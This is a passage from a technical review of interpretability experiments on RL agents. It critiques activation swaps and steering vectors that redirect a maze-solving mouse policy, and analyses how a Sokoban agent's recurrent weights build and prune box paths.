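|---|---|---|---|
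| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% | +0.38 points |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% | −0.06 points |

The difference column estimates the effect of the cheese's position. The estimate is 0.38 points for the cheese-tracking channels and about zero for the random ones, which supports the claim that the eleven channels encode the cheese's position and that the network responds to it.

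The claim that the eleven channels carry only the cheese's position does much worse. It predicts 0% in the same-position column, but the result was 0.88%. Matching the position removed only 30% of the change that occurred when the cheese could be anywhere. The eleven channels also did worse on the same-position test than the random channels, which the hypothesis does not cover.

At decision squares, matching the position had reduced the changes by almost three quarters, from 40% to 11%. The two results are compatible because the cheese and the corner require the same move at most squares, so the position of the cheese has little effect on an average over all squares. Mini and colleagues also point out that many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few decisive ones. In a maze with 200 open squares, a complete reversal at two squares and a harmless 1% shift at every square both give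 an average of 1%. Weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it would make the average more informative.

The averages were published without margins of error and come from 30 mazes and one random set of channels. The −0.06 for the random channels may be noise. If so, differences of that size mean little, but noise would have to be several times larger to produce the 0.38.

### Why matching the cheese does not remove the change

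The simplest explanation is that the eleven channels carry other information that the network uses. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. Cheese in the middle can affect roughly 100 of a channel's 256 activations, so the rest must depend on something else, such as nearby walls. Maze B is also a different size from maze A, so its corner is in a different place, and its walls may be a different colour.

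The mouse's position is another candidate. The procedure records the channels once for each source maze, presumably with the mouse at its starting square, and reuses those values for every square the mouse can occupy in maze A. If the channels carry some information about where the mouse is, the swap replaces it with the wrong position on almost every square, even when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

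The eleven channels may also be unusually influential, but influence alone can't explain the 0.88%. If a channel carried only the cheese's position, it would receive the same value from maze B as it had in maze A, so nothing would change, however influential it was. The channels must therefore carry other information, whose effect their influence would magnify.

Greater influence also doesn't easily explain the effect of position. If the random channels were more influential by a constant factor, just large enough to raise their 0.60% to 0.88%, their 0.54% would become 0.79%. The difference would then be −0.09 points, far from +0.38. The team's spot check fits this. Channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% with matched cheese and 0.31% without, while the random channel 52 changed them by 0.06% in both cases.

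This scaling is only a rough substitute for a proper control. Many random channels may have so little influence that any effect of the cheese's position would be too small to see. Cheese was the only source of reward in training, so other influential channels might also carry its position in a less visible form. If they did, the eleven channels would be less special than they look in the comparison with random channels.

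### Combinations the network never met

Mixing activations from two mazes may itself disturb the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose a layer has two activations whose ordinary values fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. This combination is off-distribution even though each value is ordinary on its own. Enough swaps will produce such a combination unless the ordinary values fill a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

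Grant, Han and colleagues argue that combining activations from two environments can be harmless if the later layers don't respond to the difference. It can be misleading if it activates a normally dormant pathway, because the resulting behaviour reveals little about how the network ordinarily works.

In a same-position swap, the eleven channels may indicate a wall where the other 117 indicate an open path. Some of the 0.88% could be a reaction to this conflict, even if the network doesn't normally need the wall information in the eleven channels. A different-position swap adds a second conflict, because the position of the real cheese also reaches the output by other routes. The network may then receive evidence of cheese in two places, which never happened in training, so some of the 40% could come from this conflict rather than from the new position.

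The procedure could make this worse, because the published steps for the 30-maze experiment generate the source mazes separately "for each channel". If that is literally what was done, the eleven channels would all indicate the same cheese position in the same-position condition but could indicate eleven different positions in the other condition. The 1.26% would then partly measure the effect of contradictory positions. Elsewhere Mini and colleagues describe a single source maze for each swap, which avoids the problem.

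### Controls that would separate the explanations

The cleanest source of activations for a different-position swap is maze A with only the cheese moved. The walls, corner, colours and mouse then match, so any change in behaviour must come from the cheese. The network might still receive conflicting information about the cheese's position, but not about the walls.

The reverse experiment would keep the cheese in place and change one other thing in the source maze:

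- the mouse's square
- a few walls far from the cheese
- the size of the maze, and with it the corner
- the colour of the walls

The change in action probabilities after each swap would show which of these contributes to the 0.88%. If moving the mouse accounted for most of it, for example, re-recording the channels for every mouse position would bring the same-position result close to zero, and the hypothesis would need only a small amendment.

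Detecting a conflict is harder, because a channel can contradict others about the walls only if it carries information about them. Researchers could remove this information instead of contradicting it, by averaging each of the eleven channels over many mazes that have the cheese in the same place. This would blur the information about the walls but keep the cheese's position. If inserting the average changed behaviour much less than inserting a single maze's values, conflict would be the likelier explanation. Averages can also be off-distribution, so this result would only be suggestive. For reasons like these, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining swaps with ablation and with control swaps of unrelated activations.

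Researchers could test whether the eleven chosen channels are special by comparing them with other sets that affect behaviour about as much. They could measure how much each of the other 117 channels changes behaviour when its activations are replaced with those from an arbitrary maze, then assemble many sets of eleven whose total effect is close to 1.26%. If hardly any of these sets had a position effect as large as 0.38 points, the chosen channels would be special for the information they carry. If many did, information about the cheese's position would be spread widely through the layer. The researchers should choose the sets on one group of mazes and test them on another, to avoid using the same data for both steps.

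Recent studies of language models control for both content and strength. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) requires a swap to outperform both a swap from a prompt with the same rule but different words and a swap of equally many randomly chosen components. The maze experiment has close counterparts to both controls, but randomly chosen components may have little effect on the output. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses a more demanding control, comparing eight directions that separate a model's thinking mode from its non-thinking mode with the eight directions in which the activations vary most. Swapping the mode-separating directions lowered accuracy by 0.117 more than swapping the high-variance ones. In the maze network, a quick first version of this control would be to swap the eleven most variable of the remaining channels,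 although a channel can vary a great deal without affecting the mouse's moves.

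## Editing activations to redirect the agent

Activation resampling can only insert values that the network produced on another maze. Mini and colleagues also set values by hand, so they could choose any square of the maze and check whether the mouse went there. If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a high value at one point in that channel should attract the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even with no cheese there.

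### One activation out of 32,768

The edit sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The researchers choose which one by scaling the target's position from the 25×25 maze grid to the 16×16 channel grid. A target in column 20 and row 10 maps to 20 × 16/25 = 12.8 and 10 × 16/25 = 6.4, so the edit goes at about column 13, row 6. Because the channel grid is coarser than the maze, the edit specifies a small area rather than an exact square. The researchers repeat it in every forward pass, which keeps the target in place as the mouse moves.

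In several published examples, the mouse walked to the target and ignored the real cheese. In others it ignored the target, much as the unedited network sometimes ignores real cheese.

The size of the edit is a bigger problem. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is roughly nine times as high. The researchers chose that value by trying a range of strengths on one maze. Tuning is reasonable if the aim is to control the mouse, but it pushes the activation far outside its normal range, where the network may respond differently than it does to an ordinary signal. The same problem affects the key-collecting agent, which can be redirected by adding a constant to a whole layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that most of the successful edits at single locations in that agent used values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

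The team also set channel 55 to −0.2, its usual value away from the cheese, everywhere except at the target. This redirected the mouse about as well, so the detailed pattern of negative values seems to matter little. That is possibly because the next residual block starts by replacing negative values with zero, although they can still reach later layers through the connection that bypasses the block. The mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the edit had erased the patch that marked it.

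Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55. Channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, so channels that look alike on inspection can affect behaviour differently.

### Scoring the edits

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues calculated a normalized path probability for each target. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct moves along the shortest path:

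P = (π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(aₜ))^(1/t)

If a path has three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance of making all three is 0.36. The normalized path probability is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Without the root, distant squares would score close to zero just because their paths are long.

The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the scores. On 13×13 mazes, the channel 55 edit averaged 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the eleven cheese-tracking channels to +1.0, a strength they had also tuned, raised the average to 0.695. The improvement is small, but +1.0 is also much closer to the values that cheese normally produces, at least in channel 55.

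These scores do not measure how often the mouse arrives, and they can be misleadingly high. Suppose the mouse makes 19 of a path's 20 moves with probability 0.99 but takes the correct branch at a junction with probability 0.05. The path still scores 0.85, even though the mouse usually goes the wrong way. The score can also be too low. A mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise moves correctly scores 0.5 but always arrives eventually. Counting arrivals, or measuring only the moves at junctions, would show more clearly how much control the edits give.

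Targets farther from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner were harder to reach. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, the average score fell from about 0.9 on that route to below 0.3 at 25 steps away. The unedited network also scores lower on distant squares, so the researchers divided each edited score by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where the mouse remained unlikely to reach the target. One member of the team guessed, without calculating, that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

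The average score also falls as mazes get larger. This seems to conflict with a remark by Alex Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, that the mouse is harder to redirect in small mazes. Both could be true, because most squares in a small maze are close to the usual route, so they score well without any edit and leave less room for improvement.

Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so Mini and colleagues think the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, but part of the gap may arise because the edit only roughly reproduces the effect of cheese on those channels. Real cheese produces a patch of activation whose shape and strength may vary by channel, whereas the edit raises a single point to the same value in all of them.

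A fairer comparison would be to record the eleven channels' activations with real cheese on the target, then insert them into a run on the same maze with the mouse on the same square but no cheese. Everything that reaches the output passes through this layer, so inserting the activations of all 128 channels would reproduce the effect of the cheese exactly. If inserting only the eleven had a weaker effect, the difference would measure what the other 117 contribute.

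### Subtracting the cheese vector

Before they found channel 55, the team had changed the mouse's behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a layer's activations. Let A(m, c, p) be the activations for a maze with walls m, cheese at c and the mouse at p. Let s be the starting square and ∅ mean that there is no cheese. The cheese vector is

v(cheese) = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

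and the edited activations are

A′(m, c, p) = A(m, c, p) + α · v(cheese)

Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector, and +1 adds it. Computing the vector takes only two forward passes, whereas the probe vectors that redirected the Sokoban agent required thousands of episodes of labelled data. The researchers compute it once for each maze, with the mouse at the start, and apply it wherever the mouse goes.

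Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of heading for the top-right corner rose, and the probability of standing still or turning back hardly changed. Using random numbers of similar size in place of the vector made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the vector's effect isn't just general damage to the network.

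Adding the vector had almost no effect. The team had at first wondered whether the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, at least in mazes where it normally ignores it.

A general motivation should also transfer between mazes, but the vector from one maze had no effect in another where the cheese was elsewhere. Peli Grietzer proposed instead that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one particular location. If so, the vector should still work in a different maze with cheese in the same place, and it did when the team tried a maze with different walls and colours. In the examples they tested, a vector transferred only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

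At the starting square, Grietzer's proposal has to be true. Subtracting the vector there gives

A(m, c, s) − [A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)] = A(m, ∅, s)

which is exactly what the network would compute without cheese. At another square p, the result matches the cheese-free maze if

A(m, c, p) − A(m, ∅, p) = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

In other words, the cheese must change the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse is.

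The network's layout guarantees this in some cases. At this layer, cheese in the middle of the picture can affect a block of about 10×10 activations in each channel, and so can the mouse. The two can interact only where their blocks overlap. If the cheese is more than about 16 maze squares, horizontally or vertically, from both the start and the mouse's current position, the blocks don't overlap and the equation holds exactly. Subtracting the vector must then have the same effect as removing the cheese, whatever the network has learned. Only maze squares closer to the cheese can provide evidence about how the network combines the cheese and the mouse.

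Mini and colleagues compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese. In two of the three mazes they show, the mouse behaved the same way in both conditions, but in the third it didn't. The third is a 5×5 maze, where the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese horizontally or vertically, so the guarantee covers only the starting square. They call hiding the cheese an important approximation to what the vector does, but not a full account. Plotting the mismatch against the mouse's distance from the cheese in all 100 mazes would show how well the approximation holds where it could fail.

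The choice of layer also matters. Subtracting a vector computed from pixels would erase the cheese from the picture. A reader of the team's forum post expected the method to keep working up to the layer where the network starts planning its moves. Comparing each layer's result with the agent's behavior in a cheese-free maze would test this. Turner reports that the team tried every available layer and picked one that seemed interesting.

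### Adding the top-right vector

Grietzer had also noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the corner of the whole picture. Turner used this to build another vector. He opened a corridor to the corner, left the cheese where it was and subtracted the activations for the original maze:

v(top-right) = A(m with corridor, c, s) − A(m, c, s)

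In the paper's main text, this subtraction is in the reverse order and one of the mazes has no cheese. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both put the maze with the corridor first, and that order fits the reported effect of adding the vector.

In one maze, the unedited mouse usually stopped in a dead end well below the corner. After Turner added the vector, the mouse went all the way up. Adding half the vector had a minor effect. With the vector at ten times its original strength, the mouse still behaved roughly reasonably, but at twenty times it became much more likely to move down or left. Over 100 mazes, adding the vector increased the probability of heading for the corner at the decision square, but subtracting it did not reduce that probability.

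Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises this priority. Subtracting the vector should then make the mouse less interested in the corner, and its failure to do so counts against this explanation. A reader of Turner's post proposed a simpler explanation, that the vector makes the network respond as if a path to the corner existed.

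A transfer test supports the reader's view that the top-right vector encodes an opening at a particular place in the picture. Top-right vectors often worked in other mazes, but one from a 3×3 maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. Small mazes sit in the middle of the picture, surrounded by wall, so an opening in the top right of a 3×3 maze is roughly in the middle of the picture. A general urge to go to the top right would not draw the mouse there.

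### Why only one direction works

The two asymmetries make sense together if each vector encodes something at a particular location. The cheese is already in the maze, so subtracting its vector removes something, while adding it again gives the network no new information. The corridor is missing from the original maze, so adding its vector has an effect, but subtracting it has nothing to remove. The next residual block also zeroes negative values, which may contribute, since pushing an activation further below zero has no effect through that block.

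This explanation assumes that the network's response to cheese levels off at about its normal strength. The +5.5 edit could still fit this assumption, because it changes only channel 55 and the high value may have to make up for the missing signal in the other channels. Adding the cheese vector doubles the signal in every channel that responds to the cheese. Researchers could check for levelling off by adding the cheese vector at strengths from 0 to 2 in a maze without cheese. If the explanation is right, most of the change in behaviour should occur by strength 1.

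The corresponding test for the top-right vector is to subtract it from the agent's activations in the maze with the corridor. Here too, the arithmetic guarantees the result at the starting square, so the researchers would have to measure the mouse's choices elsewhere. If subtracting the vector reduced corner-seeking only when the corridor was present, that would be evidence that the vector encodes the corridor.

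Turner found that among the maze networks trained with other cheese regions, subtracting the cheese vector worked in every one that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the 2×2 case was ambiguous. But in the 6×6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze he describes. One maze isn't enough to tell whether that network's response levels off at a higher signal strength or keeps increasing with the signal.

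In the 7×7 network, the mouse seemed to avoid the cheese after subtraction, whereas hiding the cheese should only make the mouse ignore it. But a mouse that can't see cheese in a side passage will also move away from it, because it leaves the passage to head for the corner. Comparing the mouse's moves after subtraction with its moves in the same maze without cheese would show whether it was really avoiding the cheese.

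When the researchers both subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner was surprised that the effects added up. Location again offers a partial explanation. When the cheese and the corridor are far apart, they affect different parts of each channel, so the two edits hardly overlap at this layer. Testing the combination with cheese close to the corner would show whether the effects still add up when the edits overlap.

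### A motivation or a belief

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's cheese-seeking motivation. A reader of their forum post asked why it wasn't the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, arguing that moving the cheese should change that belief rather than the motivation. If so, editing channel 55 would redirect the mouse by giving it a false belief, without changing what it wants.

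The team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. On this definition, changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location counts as changing its motivation. They added that any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations individually. They also argued that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each acts as a gate to a different response.

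The reader accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because the same false belief could lead to many different actions if the agent makes complicated plans. The reader thought other parts of the agent, which they would call its values, might allow more reliable control. The team agreed that editing beliefs has limits and said they were mainly interested in how training builds motivations.

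This dispute is partly about words, since the team's definition includes the belief. The rest is about what the channel does, and on that question the evidence supports the reader. Channel 55 tracks the cheese's location even when the mouse goes to the corner instead, so it doesn't indicate whether the mouse will pursue the cheese. The cheese vector also depends on location in a way that a general desire for cheese would not. The computation that weighs the cheese against the corner probably happens in later layers, perhaps among the competing pushes towards "up" and "right" that *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes.

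The two readings are hard to separate in the maze because the mouse uses the cheese's position only to go there. An agent that sometimes had to avoid the cheese would provide a clearer test. Researchers could train a new agent on mazes where reaching the cheese earns 10 points if the walls are blue and loses 10 points if they are red, with some other way to finish the level. They would then find the channels that track the cheese and insert a false cheese position on one of two equally good routes.

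In blue mazes, the mouse should take the route with the false cheese whether the channel carries a belief or an attraction. In red mazes, a channel that carries a belief should make the mouse take the other route, as real cheese would. If the channel carries an attraction, the mouse should still approach the false cheese. Some channels might track the cheese in every maze, and others only where it is worth reaching. The second kind would be closer to what the team meant by a motivation.

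An easier but weaker test can use the existing network, because the cheese's position is also useful to its critic, which estimates the return. That estimate should be higher when real cheese is close to the mouse than when it is far away. If moving the false position in channel 55 changed the estimate in the same way, the channel would be supplying a location to both the policy and the critic, as a belief should. If it changed only the mouse's moves, the channel would look more like a drive to approach, although the critic might also get the position through other channels.

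## Reading the weights of a Sokoban agent

Editing an activation shows its effect on the boards tested. A network's weights are the same for every board, so working out what they compute can support broader claims. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what the weights compute in one Sokoban agent in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of their paper on path channels. They labelled the agent's channels by hand, tested the labels, and traced how the weights between the labelled channels build a plan.

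The agent is a DRC(3,3) with 96 channels and, according to the model card *Trained learned planners*, 1,285,125 parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the hidden state h, whereas Bush and colleagues had probed the cell state c. When Taufeeque's team replaced h with its average at the start of every move, the network solved no levels. Doing the same to c lowered the solve rate by only 21%. Most of the information the network carries from one move to the next therefore seems to pass through h.

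### Labels for 96 channels

The researchers watched each channel on many boards, guessed what it tracked, and checked the guess on further boards or by changing the channel. They sorted the channels into these groups:

| Group | Channels | Where the channels are active |
|---|---|---|
| Box paths | 20 | Squares from which a box will later move in one particular direction |
| Agent paths | 10 | Squares from which the agent will later move in one particular direction |
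| Combined paths | 29 | Squares on paths in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's square (four channels) or the whole board (four channels) |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three groups together make up the 59 path channels. Some of these channels mark their squares with strongly negative values instead of positive ones, and the weights applied to them have the opposite sign to match.

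The labels vary in quality. The team's notes on some box-path channels are short and definite, but the combined group is loosely defined. One of its channels responds to boxes, walls and all possible paths to the targets. Only the 30 box-path and agent-path channels track a single direction of movement.

As a check, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear regression on 17 features of the square. Five of these were visible on the board, such as whether the square held a box or an empty target. The other twelve described future box moves, future agent moves and the next action. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were:

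| Group | All 17 features | Visible features only |
|---|---|---|
| Box paths | 66.4% | 20.8% |
| Agent paths and next action | 50.8% | 13.3% |
| Combined paths | 48.0% | 23.4% |
| Objects | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| No label | 40.2% | 15.5% |

Future moves account for much of the activity in the box-path channels, and the visible contents of a square account for little. But the visible features cover only the square itself, so they are a weak baseline, as is the one-square probe on the raw observation.

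Surprisingly, adding future moves raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels (last row) by about 25 points, as much as for the combined paths. This suggests that the unlabelled channels also carry information about the plan, and so are less distinct from the path channels than the labels imply. Nobody has found a simple description of that information.

### Two boxes crossing one square

Suppose one box will soon move right from a square, and a second box will later move down from the same square. If the network had one channel for "right" and one for "down", both would be active there, and nothing would show which move comes first.

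The network handles this with separate channels for different time horizons. Of the 20 box-path channels, the researchers labelled 13 as short-term and 7 as long-term. The short-term channels predict moves within about 10 steps very well, and the long-term ones are better for moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. In the example, a long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed, and "down" appears in a short-term channel only after that.

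Taufeeque and colleagues traced this transfer through the gates of the ConvLSTM. No new content enters a channel's cell state while the gate j is close to zero. While the move to the right is pending, the short-term "right" channel makes a large negative contribution to j in a short-term "down" channel, which keeps that channel inactive. Meanwhile, the long-term "down" channel contributes to the output gate o, but this has little effect. Once the first box has moved, the "right" channel becomes inactive at that square, j rises, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

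The researchers averaged these contributions over squares where a push to the right came before a push down, so the explanation doesn't depend on a single hand-picked board. The long-term activations for left and right also declined after the first move, but those for up did not.

### Removing what the channels remember

If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should do badly when those channels lose their memory. To test this, the researchers overwrote a group of channels with the values they would have had if the network had started with a blank memory and processed only the previous board. The overwritten channels contained what one step of computation could produce, but nothing from earlier steps.

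| Channels overwritten | Number | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The random set is an important control because overwriting 59 channels could do more damage than overwriting 37, regardless of what the channels contained. With equal numbers, overwriting the path channels still did about four times as much damage.

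Mixing fresh values with old ones, which could also have disturbed the network in the maze experiments, probably doesn't explain the result by itself. Overwriting the other 37 channels creates the same kind of mismatch and did much less harm. The 10.5% shows that those channels also store something useful, which fits the regression.

This experiment measures only how much the agent depends on stored information, so it could show no effect for an essential channel that the network recomputes from the board at every step. One object channel, which responds to boxes and targets, appears to be an example. The team's notes describe it as very important because ablating it changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels.

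### Editing channels and editing along probes

The researchers next used the labels to redirect the agent. On 10,000 moves, they changed the labelled channels so that the agent should do something other than what it was about to do. They compared the results with those of probes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, their earlier study of the same network:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
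|---|---|
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-path channels | 86.3% |
| Activations along the box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations along the agent probe | 20.7% |

These scores are generous. For the probes, the earlier study tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. For a single chosen direction, the box probe averaged only 49.3% and the agent probe 7.1%. The channel scores also count any alternative action, so 86.3% doesn't mean that a researcher can choose where a box goes 86% of the time.

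The gap for boxes is also small. The margins of error are 2.1 points for the channels and 2.5 for the probe, and the two scores come from separate experiments. For the agent's own moves, the channels did far better than the probe, though they scored only 53.2%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the agent-path channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was. Including those moves would lower the probe's score too, so it doesn't explain why the channels did better.

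They attribute the probes' lower scores to weight on channels that are only spuriously correlated with the moves. In an invented example with two channels, channel A determines whether the agent moves right. Channel B responds to targets on the right, which often coincide with moves to the right, but it doesn't affect the agent's next move. A probe trained to predict the moves might give A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.6, because both help with the prediction.

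To raise a probe's score by δ with the smallest possible change, the edit is

Δh = δ · p / ‖p‖²

where p is the list of probe weights. For δ = 10, it adds 8 to A and 6 to B. An edit based on the correct label would add all 10 to A and leave B alone. The probe's edit is therefore weaker where it matters, and it may have side effects if B does something else.

This account is plausible, but the probe edits and channel edits also differ in other ways. The earlier probes read 192 activations per square, from both h and c in all three layers, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the probe edits. A direct test would be to train a new probe that can read only the labelled channels. If its edits worked as well as the channel edits, the extra channels would probably be why the original probe's edits were weaker.

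The comparison also shows that a layer can represent the plan without using all 32 of its channels, which the probes of Bush and colleagues had left open. Single channels predict nearby moves accurately, and editing a few of them redirects the agent at least as well as editing along a probe.

### How the kernels build a path

Once the channels have labels, the weights between them become easier to read. Each connection from one channel to another is a 3×3 grid of weights, called a kernel.

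Take a corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. To reach the target, the box has to move right from each of squares 2 to 7, so those squares should become active in the "box right" channels. The table shows a simplified version of how this happens, with an arrow for each active square:

| Square | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
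| Start | | → | | | | | → | |
| After one extension | | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two extensions | | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The first arrows come from the encoder, the convolutions that process the picture. The researchers multiplied the encoder's weights by the first weights of each gate to get 9×9 filters that map the picture directly to the channels. For "box right", these filters respond to a box at or behind a square and to a target ahead of it, so the network starts a path from both the box and the target.

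Plan-extension kernels then lengthen the two segments. A forward kernel passes activation from each square to its neighbour on the right, and a backward kernel passes it to the neighbour on the left. Each convolution extends the path by one square, but several layers contain channels for the same direction, so a path can grow by several squares before the agent's next move.

A third extension would spread onto squares 1 and 8. The encoder and the object channels cancel this spread with negative contributions at the box's near side and at the target. Walls stop a path in the same way.

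If the target isn't in line with the box, the path has to turn. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels that extend a path straight, so a path usually turns only where it can't continue straight.

#### Pruning a dead end

A path that goes straight whenever possible will sometimes reach a dead end. The network corrects this with the same extension kernels. If a kernel has a weight of 0.8, a neighbour with an activation of 1 adds 0.8 to a square, and one with an activation of −1 subtracts 0.8. A strongly negative value at a wall can therefore travel back along the path, square by square, and erase it as far as the last junction, so that another branch can replace the erased one.

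Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20×20 level where the backward path from the target first ran into a dead end, then retreated and followed the right route. When they made the negative values near the wall positive, the path did not retreat, and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

They also tried the edit on 512 other levels, at moments when a planned square's activation had dropped by more than half just after a neighbouring square's activation was negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure. The evidence for pruning is good for moves planned well ahead but much weaker for imminent ones.

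#### Choosing between two routes

Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going right and then down or down and then right. Both "right" and "down" then become active on the box's square. The short-term channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so each suppresses the other, and only the stronger one stays active.

A toy calculation shows why a small lead is enough to settle the choice between two channels. Let each channel's new value be 1.2 times its own old value minus 0.4 times the other's. If "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, their difference grows by a factor of 1.6 on each pass. After four passes, "down" is at about 0.72 and "right" at about 0.06. In the real network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks ties.

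On a level with two such routes, one plan soon displaced the other. When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero, both plans stayed active, as the explanation predicts. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so a long-term plan can remain active despite a conflicting short-term one.

If the network keeps whichever path connects first or most strongly, its choice should not depend on length itself, even though every step carries a penalty. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares by putting two almost complete paths into the network's memory. The network chose the longer path when each lacked two squares, but the shorter one when the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter lacked two. In ordinary play, short paths usually connect first, so the network appears to choose them for their length.

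#### From a path to a move

The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so the weights copy the "box down" path into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The agent-path channels then extend a route from the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the direction at the agent's square, pooling spreads this direction over the whole board, and the final layers turn it into a move. After the move, the encoder's response to the new position cancels the part of the path the agent has just completed.

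This account is somewhat idealised, because the kernels in the paper's main illustrations are averages over groups of channels. When the researchers displayed the "box down" kernels individually, most did not show the expected pattern. The averages may still describe what the kernels do together, which is what the interventions mostly test, but a single kernel's weights are often a poor guide to its role.

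### What the weights say about new boards

A plan-extension kernel makes the same contribution wherever its input channel has the same values, whatever the board's size or arrangement of walls. We can therefore learn something from the weights about inputs that nobody has tried. To generalize from activations on 1,000 boards, by contrast, we have to assume that other boards will be similar.

The weights determine what each kernel contributes, but the outcome also depends on the other signals. In the DRC, the contributions add up and pass through functions that level off, and the gates multiply the results. A kernel that extends a path on one board may make no difference on another because the wall's negative signal is stronger or the gate is already fully open.

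Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoided part of this difficulty by changing the network. Their layers multiply two weighted sums and omit the usual activation function. Any output is xᵀQx, where x is the input and the matrix Q depends only on the weights, so one can analyse the whole layer without running it on data. In one test, they used the weights alone to find the hidden image that an image classifier used to label its inputs. The Sokoban agent's gates prevent such a complete analysis of its weights.

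The largest weights can also mislead in language models, so evidence from weights still needs to be accompanied by experiments. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examined a feature that is active on variants of the word "all". Some of its strong connections to earlier features also appeared when the model processed a sentence. But the words with the strongest weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to what the feature does.

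The researchers tested the Sokoban agent on large boards, though it had trained only on 10×10 levels. Because the network's final layers accept only that size, they replaced these layers with a small linear probe that predicts the next action at any board size. With the probe, the network solved a zigzag level up to 15×15 but no larger, and it solved the dead-end level at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40.

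The path channels suggested why. On the 40×40 board, their activations faded as the path grew, and the path got no farther than 10 to 15 squares. If each extension keeps 90% of the previous square's activation, about 21% is left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise this factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would no longer fade, and the levelling functions would keep it from growing without limit.

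The researchers made this change to all the kernels that read the hidden state. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level at 40×40. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 result, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network looping on that level at 1.4, so 1.2 is probably correct.

A diagnosis based on small boards led to a repair on much larger ones, which strongly supports the explanation of path extension. The support would be stronger if the repair had been more specific. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, although the explanation seems to imply that those are the kernels that matter. The other hidden-state kernels must contribute something that the explanation leaves out. The modified network also failed on still larger levels, because the signal faded again.

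### Automatic labels and four more networks

Because labelling by hand is slow, Taufeeque and colleagues also labelled channels with a program that scores them by AUC. For rightward box movement, a channel's AUC is the probability that it is more active on a square from which a box will move right than on one from which a box won't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program accepts a label if the channel's AUC for that movement is above 0.95.

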